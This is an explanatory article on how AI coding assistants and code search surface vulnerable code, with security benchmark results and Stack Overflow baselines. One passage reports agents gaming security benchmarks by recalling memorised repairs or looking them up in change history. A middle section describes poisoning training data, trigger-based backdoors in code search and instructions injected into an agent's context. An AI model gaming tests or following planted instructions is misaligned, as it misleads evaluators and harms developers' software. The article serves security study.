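# Vulnerable code recommended by AI coding tools and code search

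## How coding tools choose the code they show, and who can influence it

AI coding tools find, suggest or write source code. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as leak data or run an outsider's commands. Developers have long copied code, including its flaws, from forums and public projects, but these tools use a ranking formula or a language model to choose code, mostly for relevance or likelihood. An attacker who can change the material the tools draw on may be able to influence the result.

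### A flaw that passes the tests

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of software flaws, a numbered public list run by the US non-profit MITRE. It lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). SQL injection (CWE-89), one of the best known, ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

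SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by the customer's name. A developer could write the lookup in two ways:

```
# Version A: joins the name into the text of the query
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Version B: sends the name separately, as a parameter
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", [name])
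```

Both versions return Tom's balance when a visitor types `tom`. Another visitor might type `tom' or '1'='1`, the textbook input in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. In version A, the quotation mark after `tom` closes the name, and the database treats the rest as part of the command, which now returns every row where the name is Tom or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every account. Version B is a parameterised query. The database receives the finished command and the name separately, so it looks for a customer whose name is the entire input and finds nobody.

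Both versions pass an ordinary functional test, which checks that a program does its job on typical input. To catch version A, a tester has to think of hostile input, or at least a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the query. A developer who keeps code because it works therefore knows very little about which version it is.

Four other flaws recur in studies of coding tools, and ordinary tests tend to miss them too:

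- Weak encryption mode: the AES cipher scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, and in its simplest mode, ECB, identical blocks come out identical, so patterns in the data stay visible.
- Fixed key: the developer writes the encryption key into the source code, and anyone who can read the code can decrypt the data.
- Command injection (CWE-78, ninth in MITRE's ranking): the same mistake as version A, made with an operating-system command instead of a database query.
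- Unsalted or outdated password hash: a site stores a scrambled form of each password, the hash. If it adds no random value (a salt) for each user, equal passwords get equal hashes, and an old, fast function such as MD5 makes guessing cheap.

### Code search and its ranking

A code search engine takes a question in plain language and returns existing code from a large collection. Early engines matched keywords, which works poorly because a question in English and the code that answers it may share few words. *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's shift to neural networks.

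In neural code search, a network turns the question and every snippet in the collection into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Training moves a snippet's embedding towards the embedding of a description that fits it. The search engine then returns the snippets whose embeddings are near the question's. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019), an early public benchmark, set up its engine this way.

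The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. Picture each list as an arrow: the measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. For a question q and a snippet c it is

s(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖),

where the top multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the procedure. Say the question "get a customer's balance by name" has the embedding (4, 3), and the collection holds three snippets. All the numbers are invented.

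| Snippet | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, joined strings | (12, 5) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Version B, parameterised | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 2 |
| A function that reads a file | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 3 |

For version A, the calculation is (4×12 + 3×5) / (5×13) = 63/65, or 0.97. The vulnerable snippet ranks first because its flaw doesn't lower its score. Versions A and B do the same job in nearly the same words, so their embeddings are close together and a small difference in score determines their order.

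The training explains why. Xie and colleagues describe triplets: a question q, a correct snippet c⁺ and a wrong one c⁻ drawn at random. The network adjusts itself to reduce

max(0, δ − s(q, c⁺) + s(q, c⁻)),

which reaches zero once the correct snippet beats the wrong one by a margin δ. "Correct" here means that the snippet answers the question. Real questions with verified answers are expensive to collect, so researchers often let the comment on a function stand in for the question. Anyone who publishes commented code may thus end up supplying training pairs.

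Commercial engines use a more demanding version of this. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, trains the search model behind its Copilot assistant on near misses instead of random wrong answers. In a search for the method that finds a single item by name, the old model ranked a function called `find` first, while the new one ranks the correct function, `findOne`, first. GitHub's retrieval score rose from 0.362 to 0.498, and the rate at which C# developers accepted code more than doubled. GitHub's listed tests all measure matching (questions to code, code to summaries, code to similar code, and problems to fixes), and none measures security. Better matching could well lead developers to adopt more of what the engine finds, including flawed code.

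### Completion, generation and agents

Code completion starts from what the developer has typed. In an example from *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a developer types the name of an encryption function and an opening bracket, and the tool lists likely parameters. Code generation starts from a description, such as a request for AES encryption in Python, and returns a whole piece of code.

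Modern tools of both kinds run on language models trained to predict what comes next in huge amounts of mostly public code. The model writes one small chunk of text at a time, favouring likely continuations of its context, which includes the request, the open files and anything else the tool supplies. After this initial training, companies train the models further, so the output doesn't depend only on how often a pattern appeared in the original training data. But nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a likely continuation is safe.

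Many assistants also search before they answer and add what they find to the context, a step called retrieval. Code search is therefore now part of these tools. GitHub (2025) says retrieval helps suggestions follow a project's own style and conventions, which is useful if those conventions are sound. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced the same kind of search for the company's coding agent, which then finished tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality.

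A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. A program sends the model the developer's request along with standing instructions. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the developer gets a closing message, and the main output is usually edited code on the developer's machine.

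An agent gathers much of its own context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can read the project's files, search the web, load the project's file of standing instructions, and run any command the developer could, including package managers. It can also run the project's tests and fix failures. If those are functional tests, version A passes them, so the agent has no failure to fix.

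### When nobody is attacking

Coding tools can recommend vulnerable code without an attacker's involvement. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a model that learns from public code reproduces the insecurity of that code, and models with similar training data share many of the same flaws. One early test of Copilot, cited by Oh and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs generated for security-sensitive tasks. A search engine repeats bad practice more directly, by returning the original flawed code.

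Without interference, flaws in the code that these tools suggest cluster wherever common practice is bad, and a criminal has to search for them. An attacker who steers the tool can choose the flaw and the kind of request that brings it up, and so knows beforehand what to look for in other people's software. The finished code may look the same whether a model learned it from many careless tutorials or from one planted file.

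### What the attacker wants, and where the attacker can reach

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) defines the attacker's aim as getting a chosen weakness into the victim's project and keeping it there. The developer acts in good faith. The attacker controls neither the developer's machine nor the request, but can influence material that the tool learns from, searches, reads or installs.

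**Training data.** Poisoning means adding chosen material to a tool's training data to change what the tool recommends. The term also covers tampering with what a tool retrieves. The company that builds the model selects and filters the training data, but people outside the company wrote most of the code it chooses from. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), an attacker can publish repositories and inflate their popularity so that they are collected for training. Oh and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which the attacker uploads a complete poisoned model to a model-sharing site and waits for people to use it.

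Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a word in the request or part of a variable name. Without it the tool behaves normally, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. The trigger is separate from the flaw. In the code search attack described in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), it is a harmless fragment of a name that moves already vulnerable code up the results. The attacker needs only a small part of the training data and does not have to control the training or know the model's design. Some poisoning needs no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes training sets in which vulnerable code replaces safe code for the same task, so that a request for the task is enough to produce the flaw.

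Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size they tried, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The old assumption was that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training set, which would be impractical for a large model. An attack that needs only 250 documents looks feasible. However, the experiment set an easy target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor made models produce gibberish, and that the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The experiment did not test whether 250 documents would also plant a subtle coding flaw in one of those systems.

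**The searchable collection.** An attacker can plant an example in the collection the tool searches, without changing the model. If the collection draws on public code, publishing the example may be enough. If it is a company's own repository, the attacker needs permission to change files there, or needs someone with that permission to accept a contribution. Whoever runs the index decides what it includes. The planted examples in *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) perform the requested task correctly but contain a working flaw, and their comments describe them as secure. A defender who finds such an example can delete it, which is much easier than removing something a model learned in training.

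**The model's context.** Text can do harm even if it isn't code. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes this to a weakness in the design of generative models: they take in data and instructions through one channel, so anyone who controls a document the model reads can insert an instruction into it. Munir and colleagues list four routes: a forum answer or blog post that a developer copies, a comment in a third-party library, a file in a shared repository, and the output of another tool. An attacker needs to be able to write to only one of these. In principle, developers control the context by choosing which files to open, but they seldom read every line, and an agent opens files without being asked.

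Role labels give products a partial defence. Bolin explains that OpenAI's agent labels every item in the prompt with a role, and some roles take priority over others. But the standing instructions the agent collects from several sources have the same role as the developer's typed request. The labels help only to the extent that the program assigns them well and the model follows them.

**Package registries.** Most programs install ready-made packages of code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an account can generally publish a package under an unclaimed name, though the registry's operator can remove it later. Munir and colleagues cite a count of 174 malicious packages from real attacks, and a finding that more than 100,000 other packages can depend on a single popular one. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and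 an attacker can register the invented name. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains also worried that attackers could post fake packages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for models to learn from.

### From suggestion to released software

A flaw on the screen has harmed nobody yet. The developer has to keep it, and then it has to get past whatever review and testing follow. The chance that it reaches released software is a product:

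P(released) = P(shown) × P(adopted, if shown) × P(survives review, if adopted).

In an invented example, a tool shows vulnerable code in answer to 20% of requests, developers keep it in 50% of those cases, and 40% of what they keep survives review. The flaw then reaches released software in 4% of requests (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40), or 40 out of 1,000. Halving any one of these rates halves the result, so a company that cannot change its model can get the same benefit from better review.

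The formula is exact only if each factor is the rate among cases that got through the previous step. Studies rarely measure the factors this way. Most measure one factor, on their own tasks and with their own participants, so multiplying rates from different studies gives a rough guess at best. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments, which start with the planted instruction already in the model's context and stop at the code the model writes. The factors also depend on each other. For example, a comment that calls a flawed example secure may make the tool more likely to use it, the developer more likely to keep it and a reviewer more likely to approve it.

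With agents, the first two steps can nearly merge. Anthropic's agent has a manual mode, in which the developer approves each edit, and another that edits files without asking. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Such a classifier probably treats a database query built by joining strings like any other edit. If the developer does not read the query either, they adopt the flaw by default, and only a later review can catch it before release.

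## Code copied from Stack Overflow before AI assistants

In the 2010s, before AI assistants, programmers who got stuck usually searched the web and ended up on Stack Overflow, where answers often include code that is ready to paste. Several research groups measured how copying this code affected security, mostly in Android apps. Their results are the closest thing to a baseline for judging AI tools.

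### Four sources of help in a laboratory

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe a survey and an experiment that they first published in 2016. For the survey, they emailed 50,000 developers with Android apps on Google Play. Only 295 finished it, so the respondents may not be typical. Most of those who had looked up encryption or certificates did so the way they looked up anything else, usually starting with a search engine or Stack Overflow. But for Android permissions, the most popular source was official documentation.

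The experiment had 54 participants, 89% of them students. Each got a half-finished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes per task. One task was to store the user's login name and password on the phone. Another was to set up an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate had the wrong name. The other two were to let the same developer's other apps call part of this one, and to make a button dial a support number. Every task had a secure and an insecure solution, and the researchers checked beforehand that each source of help contained a secure one. The instructions did not mention security as a goal.

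The participants formed four groups of 13 or 14 people, which differed in what they could read.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Two programming books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Official Android documentation only | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |

Participants using Stack Overflow solved 67% of tasks, compared with 40% for those using only the official documentation, but 51% of their working solutions were secure, compared with 86%. Both differences were statistically significant, and they are usually summarized as Stack Overflow helping code work but making it less secure. However, the two groups produced the same number of solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group had 14 more working solutions and 14 more insecure ones.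 Participants with only the documentation could often explain what a secure solution required but failed to write it, so they had less working code to release. The group assigned books produced the most solutions that were both working and secure, though only six of its 14 members had ever used books while programming.

Access to the official documentation didn't ensure secure code either. Everyone in the free-choice group opened it, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow, where they often copied a snippet as time ran out. Across all groups, participants thinking aloud didn't mention security in 79% of tasks, and only four people typed "secure" or "security" into a search. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. The 14 current or recent professionals wrote more working code than the other participants, but their code was about equally secure.

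Acar and colleagues also read the Stack Overflow pages that participants had visited. Of 41 relevant pages, 20 offered code to paste, and all the code on 10 of those was insecure. Only three of these 10 discussed the security consequences.

### Looking for copies in 1.3 million apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1,305,820 free Google Play apps for code from Stack Overflow to measure how much of it ends up in released software, which a timed exercise with students can't show. They started with a March 2016 download of all Stack Overflow posts. From the Android posts, they kept 3,834 distinct snippets that call a security library, for example to encrypt data or check a certificate.

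Two reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a snippet as insecure only if the problem was obvious, such as an outdated cipher, a fixed key or a certificate check that accepts everything. If security depended on a value the developer would fill in later, they counted the snippet as secure. A classifier trained on these labels, using only the words in the code and how often they occur, then rated 1,161 snippets (30%) in the whole set insecure. In its best test run it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged seven of 188 secure ones, so the 30% is an estimate.

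Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, which rules out a simple text search. The researchers therefore translated snippets and apps into a common intermediate form and described each block of code by a list of numbers, roughly how many instructions of each type it contains and how data passes between them. They compared two lists x and y by their Jaccard similarity,

J(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ),

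and required at least 0.91. To take invented numbers, a snippet with counts (4, 3, 3) and an app with counts (4, 3, 4) score 10/11, or 0.909, which just fails. The app also had to contain all the snippet's fixed values and calls to security functions. A developer who edited a copy substantially would escape the count.

Security-related snippets appeared in 200,672 apps (15.4% of those studied), and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of that 97.9% is due to a single snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps, or 92% of those with insecure code. All the other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all apps studied.

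The most common snippet switches off certificate checking. When an app connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its web address to its encryption key. The app is supposed to check the certificate, but Android lets developers replace the standard check with their own. In this snippet the replacement is empty, so the app accepts any certificate. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can then pose as the bank and read the traffic (a man-in-the-middle attack). The snippet probably spread because developers who get a certificate error while testing search for the error message, and pasting in this code makes the error disappear.

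It's less clear that all these apps got the code from Stack Overflow. An empty method has no instructions to compare, so the researchers matched the empty certificate checks by their method names. An app whose developer copied the same empty check from a tutorial would probably match too. The direction of copying is also uncertain. Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 matched code in a question and only 40,786 matched code in an answer. Code in a question is often what the asker has already written or found elsewhere, so some of it may have been in apps before it was posted on the site.

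Fischer and colleagues concede that a third source could have supplied the code to both Stack Overflow and the apps, but they think Stack Overflow is very likely the origin, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. This correlation is decent evidence, although a common programming problem could produce both the views and the shortcut. Insecure snippets with a warning in the comments also appeared in more apps than those without one, and the dominant snippet had warnings. The warnings clearly didn't stop the copying, but this doesn't mean they encouraged it, because popular snippets attract more comments.

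A match shows that the released app contains the dangerous code, but not that anyone can exploit it. An attacker gains something from the empty certificate check only if the app uses that code for a real connection, the connection carries something worth stealing, and the attacker can get between the phone and the server. The researchers rate the risk from this snippet as high based on earlier work on Android apps, but they didn't attack the apps they counted. For the 18,000 apps with a snippet that encrypts in ECB mode, the damage depends on what the app encrypts. The risk from a fixed key is clearer, since an attacker can usually extract the key by reverse engineering the app.

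### Password storage, where copying helped

The best evidence in favour of copying comes from a series of experiments at the University of Bonn. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017), 20 computer science students had a working day to write a social network's registration page. The researchers told half to store passwords securely and the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. None of the second group stored passwords securely.

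*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, including 18 from the first sample, and logged everything they pasted. This time a solution counted as secure if it hashed the password at all. Twelve students met that standard, all from the half given explicit instructions, and all 12 had copied code for storing passwords from the web. None of the 23 students who copied no such code produced a secure solution.

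Copying didn't guarantee security, since five of the 17 copiers handed in insecure code. The researchers counted someone as a copier only if they had pasted an example of password storage, and people mostly look for one when they are trying to store passwords properly. Fourteen of the 17 copiers came from the group with explicit instructions, and 14 people in that group attempted a secure solution. So the experiment probably can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of trying. Still, nobody in this sample wrote secure password storage without copying an example, so advice to stop copying looks rather unhelpful.

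The security of the students' solutions depended largely on the code they copied. The researchers scored each solution out of seven, with points for features such as a random salt and a slow hash function. Nine of the 12 scored six, and they had used pages with strong, current methods. One student followed a 2013 tutorial and used 1,000 rounds of hashing, although the recommendation had since risen to 10,000. Another combined code from four websites and scored two. One of the examples took a salt as an input without showing how to create it, and the student left the salt out.

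The programming framework mattered in the same way. Half the students used Spring, which has a built-in password function with safe settings, and every secure Spring solution scored six. The other half used JSF, which has no such function, and their secure solutions scored between two and six. Someone who pastes an example that calls a well-designed function has few chances to make a mistake.

These were students at one university, and some said they had skipped security because it was only a study. Freelancers who got no reminder about security did somewhat better than the students. In *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020), five of 21 such freelancers submitted secure code, compared with 15 of 22 who had explicit instructions. An earlier study hired freelancers for what looked like a real project. According to The Register (2019), 16 of them submitted code copied from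 the internet, and some tried to protect passwords with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit instructions also steered developers towards secure results when they had AI assistants.

What people searched for explains both the Android and the password results. A student told to store passwords securely searches for secure password storage and finds pages by people who care about it. A developer with a certificate error searches for a way to get rid of the error, and switching off the check is a relevant answer. Both copy what they find. For this reason, *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) proposed re-ranking search results to favour secure examples, which would help developers who never think to ask for security.

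### The same kind of question, put to a chatbot

Unlike a forum page, a chat assistant can read a developer's own code and point out a flaw that the developer didn't ask about. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens by giving 300 Stack Overflow questions containing vulnerable code to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Stack Overflow users had pointed out the flaw in half of the questions.

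The models warned about the flaw in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. One person asked why a script that fetched web pages was adding stray characters to its output. The script also contained the setting `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking, the most common flaw in the Android apps. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none of their answers mentioned the setting. The models detected exposed secrets and unfiltered input more reliably than code that lets outsiders choose which file a program opens.

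The researchers chose the questions so that people had flagged exactly half of them, so the results can't show how often people normally flag problems or whether the chatbots were worse than the forum. The closest figure comes from the study by Acar and colleagues, in which three of 10 insecure pages discussed security, but that sample is tiny and of a different kind. When the models did warn, they usually explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than Stack Overflow users had. All three models are several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

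Sajadi and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to the request helped somewhat on a sample of 50 questions. They also built a tool that scans the developer's code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known patterns of flaws, and passes the findings to the model, which then gave safer answers. Adding the phrase requires a developer to be thinking about security already, but the automatic scan also covers a developer who only wants to remove the stray characters.

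## How often assistants write vulnerable code when nobody attacks them

An assistant that writes code can add new flaws, as well as overlook those already in a developer's code. Since 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, researchers have measured how often assistants add flaws.

### Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran an early, often-cited test of Copilot. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely. Of these, 54 covered 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, with three scenarios for each weakness. They left out the other seven because those depend on the design of a whole system. Another 17 scenarios were variations on a single database query, and the last 18 asked for hardware designs.

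Copilot offered up to 25 completions per scenario, which gave the researchers 1,689 usable programs. They checked each program only for the flaw its scenario was meant to expose, using CodeQL where it had a suitable rule and reading the code themselves where it didn't. They didn't test whether the programs worked as intended. About 40% of the programs had the flaw.

The 40% is a failure rate on risky tasks, as is nearly every figure that follows. People sometimes take it as the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable, but every scenario was a place where a serious mistake was possible, and a lot of code isn't like that. A function that sorts a list, for example, has no password to store and no query to build. If one request in ten were as risky as these scenarios and the other nine carried no risk (an invented proportion), the same Copilot would write flawed code for 4% of requests.

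### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Copilot finished a few lines at a time in 2021, but agents now write whole files. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest test of the security of agents' code, collected 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 came from public records of flaws in known software. Security experts rebuilt the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

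For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the affected code and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes, for a total of 450 tasks. The smallest tasks cover one or more functions (155 lines on average), the medium ones whole files (1,782 lines), and the largest a small project or a big piece of a larger one (4,120 lines). The specification describes what the code must do without mentioning security.

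Hidden functional tests grade the result, along with hidden security tests that attack the running program. The security tests had to fail on the original vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code, while the functional tests had to pass on both. To check that the security tests weren't just matching words in the code, the researchers also pasted the text of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs. If the security tests passed this copy, the researchers dropped the task. One existing test they examined could be satisfied by adding a single comment.

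Six agents attempted every task once, at their highest reasoning setting and without internet access.

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Secure share of working code | Secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
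| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The top two models differ by only two tasks out of 450 in code that is both secure and working, so their order means little. Kimi-K3 wrote the most working code and the least secure code. The last column shows the share of the 150 vulnerabilities that a model avoided at every size. This share is low even for the best model, so avoiding a flaw once is poor evidence that a model will avoid it again.

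In one task, a small choice decided whether the code was vulnerable. The agent had to rewrite part of a Java program that attaches disks by running a system command, which includes text that users can store. Four models passed the parts of the command as a list, so the stored text could not run as a separate command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one string, the same mistake as in version A of the bank query. All six programs passed the functional tests.

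Results varied widely by type of flaw. On memory-safety tasks, where the usual defence is a check that the program stays within its own data, 34.3% of attempts across the six models were both secure and working. The rate was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.7% for exposure of private information. In a request-forgery task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the server fetches whatever address a user supplies. The hidden tests supplied the address of a system file on the server, and every model's code read the file. The actual repair confines the server to one folder, a restriction that isn't in the specification.

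Hardly any operator would want strangers reading the server's system files, so the lack of instructions about which files were off limits is a weak excuse in the LocalAI task. It is a better excuse where a test depends on which data a particular business considers private, but few tasks do. Removing all 15 request-forgery and information-exposure scenarios would raise the best model's score only to about 27%.

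The 25.1% also doesn't show whether agents are worse than people, because every vulnerability in the set comes from a project whose developers had already made the mistake. The researchers favoured public cases whose fixes changed many lines and files. A sample of ordinary programming work would almost certainly give a higher figure.

Other features of the design could have shifted the scores, though probably not by much. The team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, but it scored in the middle of the models tested. The specifications came from an agent that could see the vulnerable code but not the repair, which might have biased the wording towards the vulnerable design, so five experts checked every clause for this. Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

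### Similar results from other agent tests

*SecureVibeBench* (2025) has 105 tasks in C and C++, taken from vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The best agent produced secure and working code for 23.8% of them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks built from past security repairs. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced secure and working code for 11.8% of those.

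Newer models do better on SusVibes. Endor Labs, a security company, runs a version of this test as a leaderboard called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.5 running in the code editor Cursor ranks first, with 24.0% of its solutions secure and 84.9% working. In OpenAI's own agent, Codex, 22.4% of the same model's solutions were secure and 62.6% worked. The software around the model therefore made a large difference to whether the code worked but very little to whether it was secure.

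In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for the study but left its design and conclusions to Kabanov. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for.

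Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* describes the 24% to 36% differently, as a share of the working code. If 90% of answers worked, that would be 22% to 32% of all answers. The difference is small here, but it shows how easily people can change the base of a percentage when they retell a result.

The best agents are near 25% in most of these tests. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the tests start from known vulnerabilities and so share a bias towards hard cases. The vulnerabilities are also public, so a model may have read the repair during training. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* reports that such recall was the most common form of cheating its audit confirmed. Some agents also looked up the repair in the project's change history. Wu and colleagues deleted that history, but a model could still use a repair it had memorised.

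### Veracode's series

Veracode has the longest series of results. It sells code scanners, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that AI-written code needs scanning. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains the method. A model completes a function from a comment that describes it, with no security guidance. Veracode's static scanner, which analyses code without running it, then checks the completed code for a known flaw.

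The 80 tasks cover four flaws in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), with five tasks per flaw in each language. The flaws are SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website inserts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so the text can run as a program in someone else's browser. In log injection, unfiltered input lets an outsider forge entries in a program's logs.

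The average pass rate in Veracode's tests was 55% in the first report in 2025 and again in spring 2026. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from July, reported an average of 56%, with GPT-5.5 first at 68%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, the newest models in any of these tests, tied for first place at 73%.

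Veracode called this a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on what it described as the same 80-task test. Compared with that score, the improvement was one percentage point, or about one task.

The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the gain may come from a different selection of models. The leading companies' scores did improve. OpenAI's best score rose from 68% to 73%, and Anthropic's Opus line rose from 62% for version 4.8 to 73% for version 5.5. The 62% is a July figure reported by Underhill (2026) in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

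Vonk also found that the October figures don't add up. The scores on the leaderboard average 62%, but the pass rates for the four flaws average only 50.4%:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk suggests that the categories may be weighted differently. That seems unlikely if Veracode kept its usual design, in which each flaw gets 20 of the 80 tasks. The spring figures have the same gap, with a headline of 55% and an average of 49% across the four flaws. Perhaps the breakdowns cover more models, including older ones. Either way, the rates by flaw are probably more useful than the headline, since an average poorly describes a tool that nearly always avoids one flaw and nearly always introduces another.

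### Why 73% and 25% can both be right

Much of the difference between Veracode's 73% and the 25.1% from Wu and colleagues comes from how the two teams decide that code is secure.

A static scanner checks code against a set of written rules, so it can miss flaws that no rule covers and flag code that no attacker could exploit. Attacking the running program proves that a flaw exists if the attack succeeds, but if it fails, the program may still have flaws that the testers didn't think to attack. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, criticised one of Kabanov's two benchmarks for depending on static analysis. They also found that many of the benchmark's code samples contained comments about insecure practices, and that models scored 12.2% to 22.2% better once those comments were removed.

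Veracode asks for a single function, while Wu and colleagues often ask for thousands of lines. In Wu and colleagues' results, however, function-sized tasks were no safer than larger ones. GPT-5.6-Sol produced code that was both secure and working for 20.0% of the function tasks and 30.7% of the largest tasks.

The choice of tasks matters more, as the results for individual flaws show. In Veracode's October test, 83.7% of answers avoided SQL injection, compared with only 23.7% of working answers in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. For cross-site scripting the order reverses, with 18% on Veracode's test and 34.7% on the benchmark, so neither test is easier for every flaw. The benchmark has only eight SQL injection scenarios, all from places where a real team had made a mistake, and some may need more than a standard parameterised query. For cross-site scripting, a scanner that checks only one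 function may flag text that another part of a complete program would have cleaned.

The reported rate of vulnerable code also depends on the denominator. Suppose an agent writes programs for 100 requests, and 90 of them work. Real attacks succeed against 65 of the working programs and fail against the other 25. Five of the 10 broken programs also resist the attacks, perhaps only because they never start. A static scanner with rules for a few common flaws finds nothing wrong in 60 of the 100 programs.

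| What the tester counts | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the scanner passes | 60/100 | 60% secure |
| Programs that resist the attacks, working or not | 30/100 | 30% secure |
| Secure share of working programs | 25/90 | 28% secure |
| Secure and working programs | 25/100 | 25% secure |
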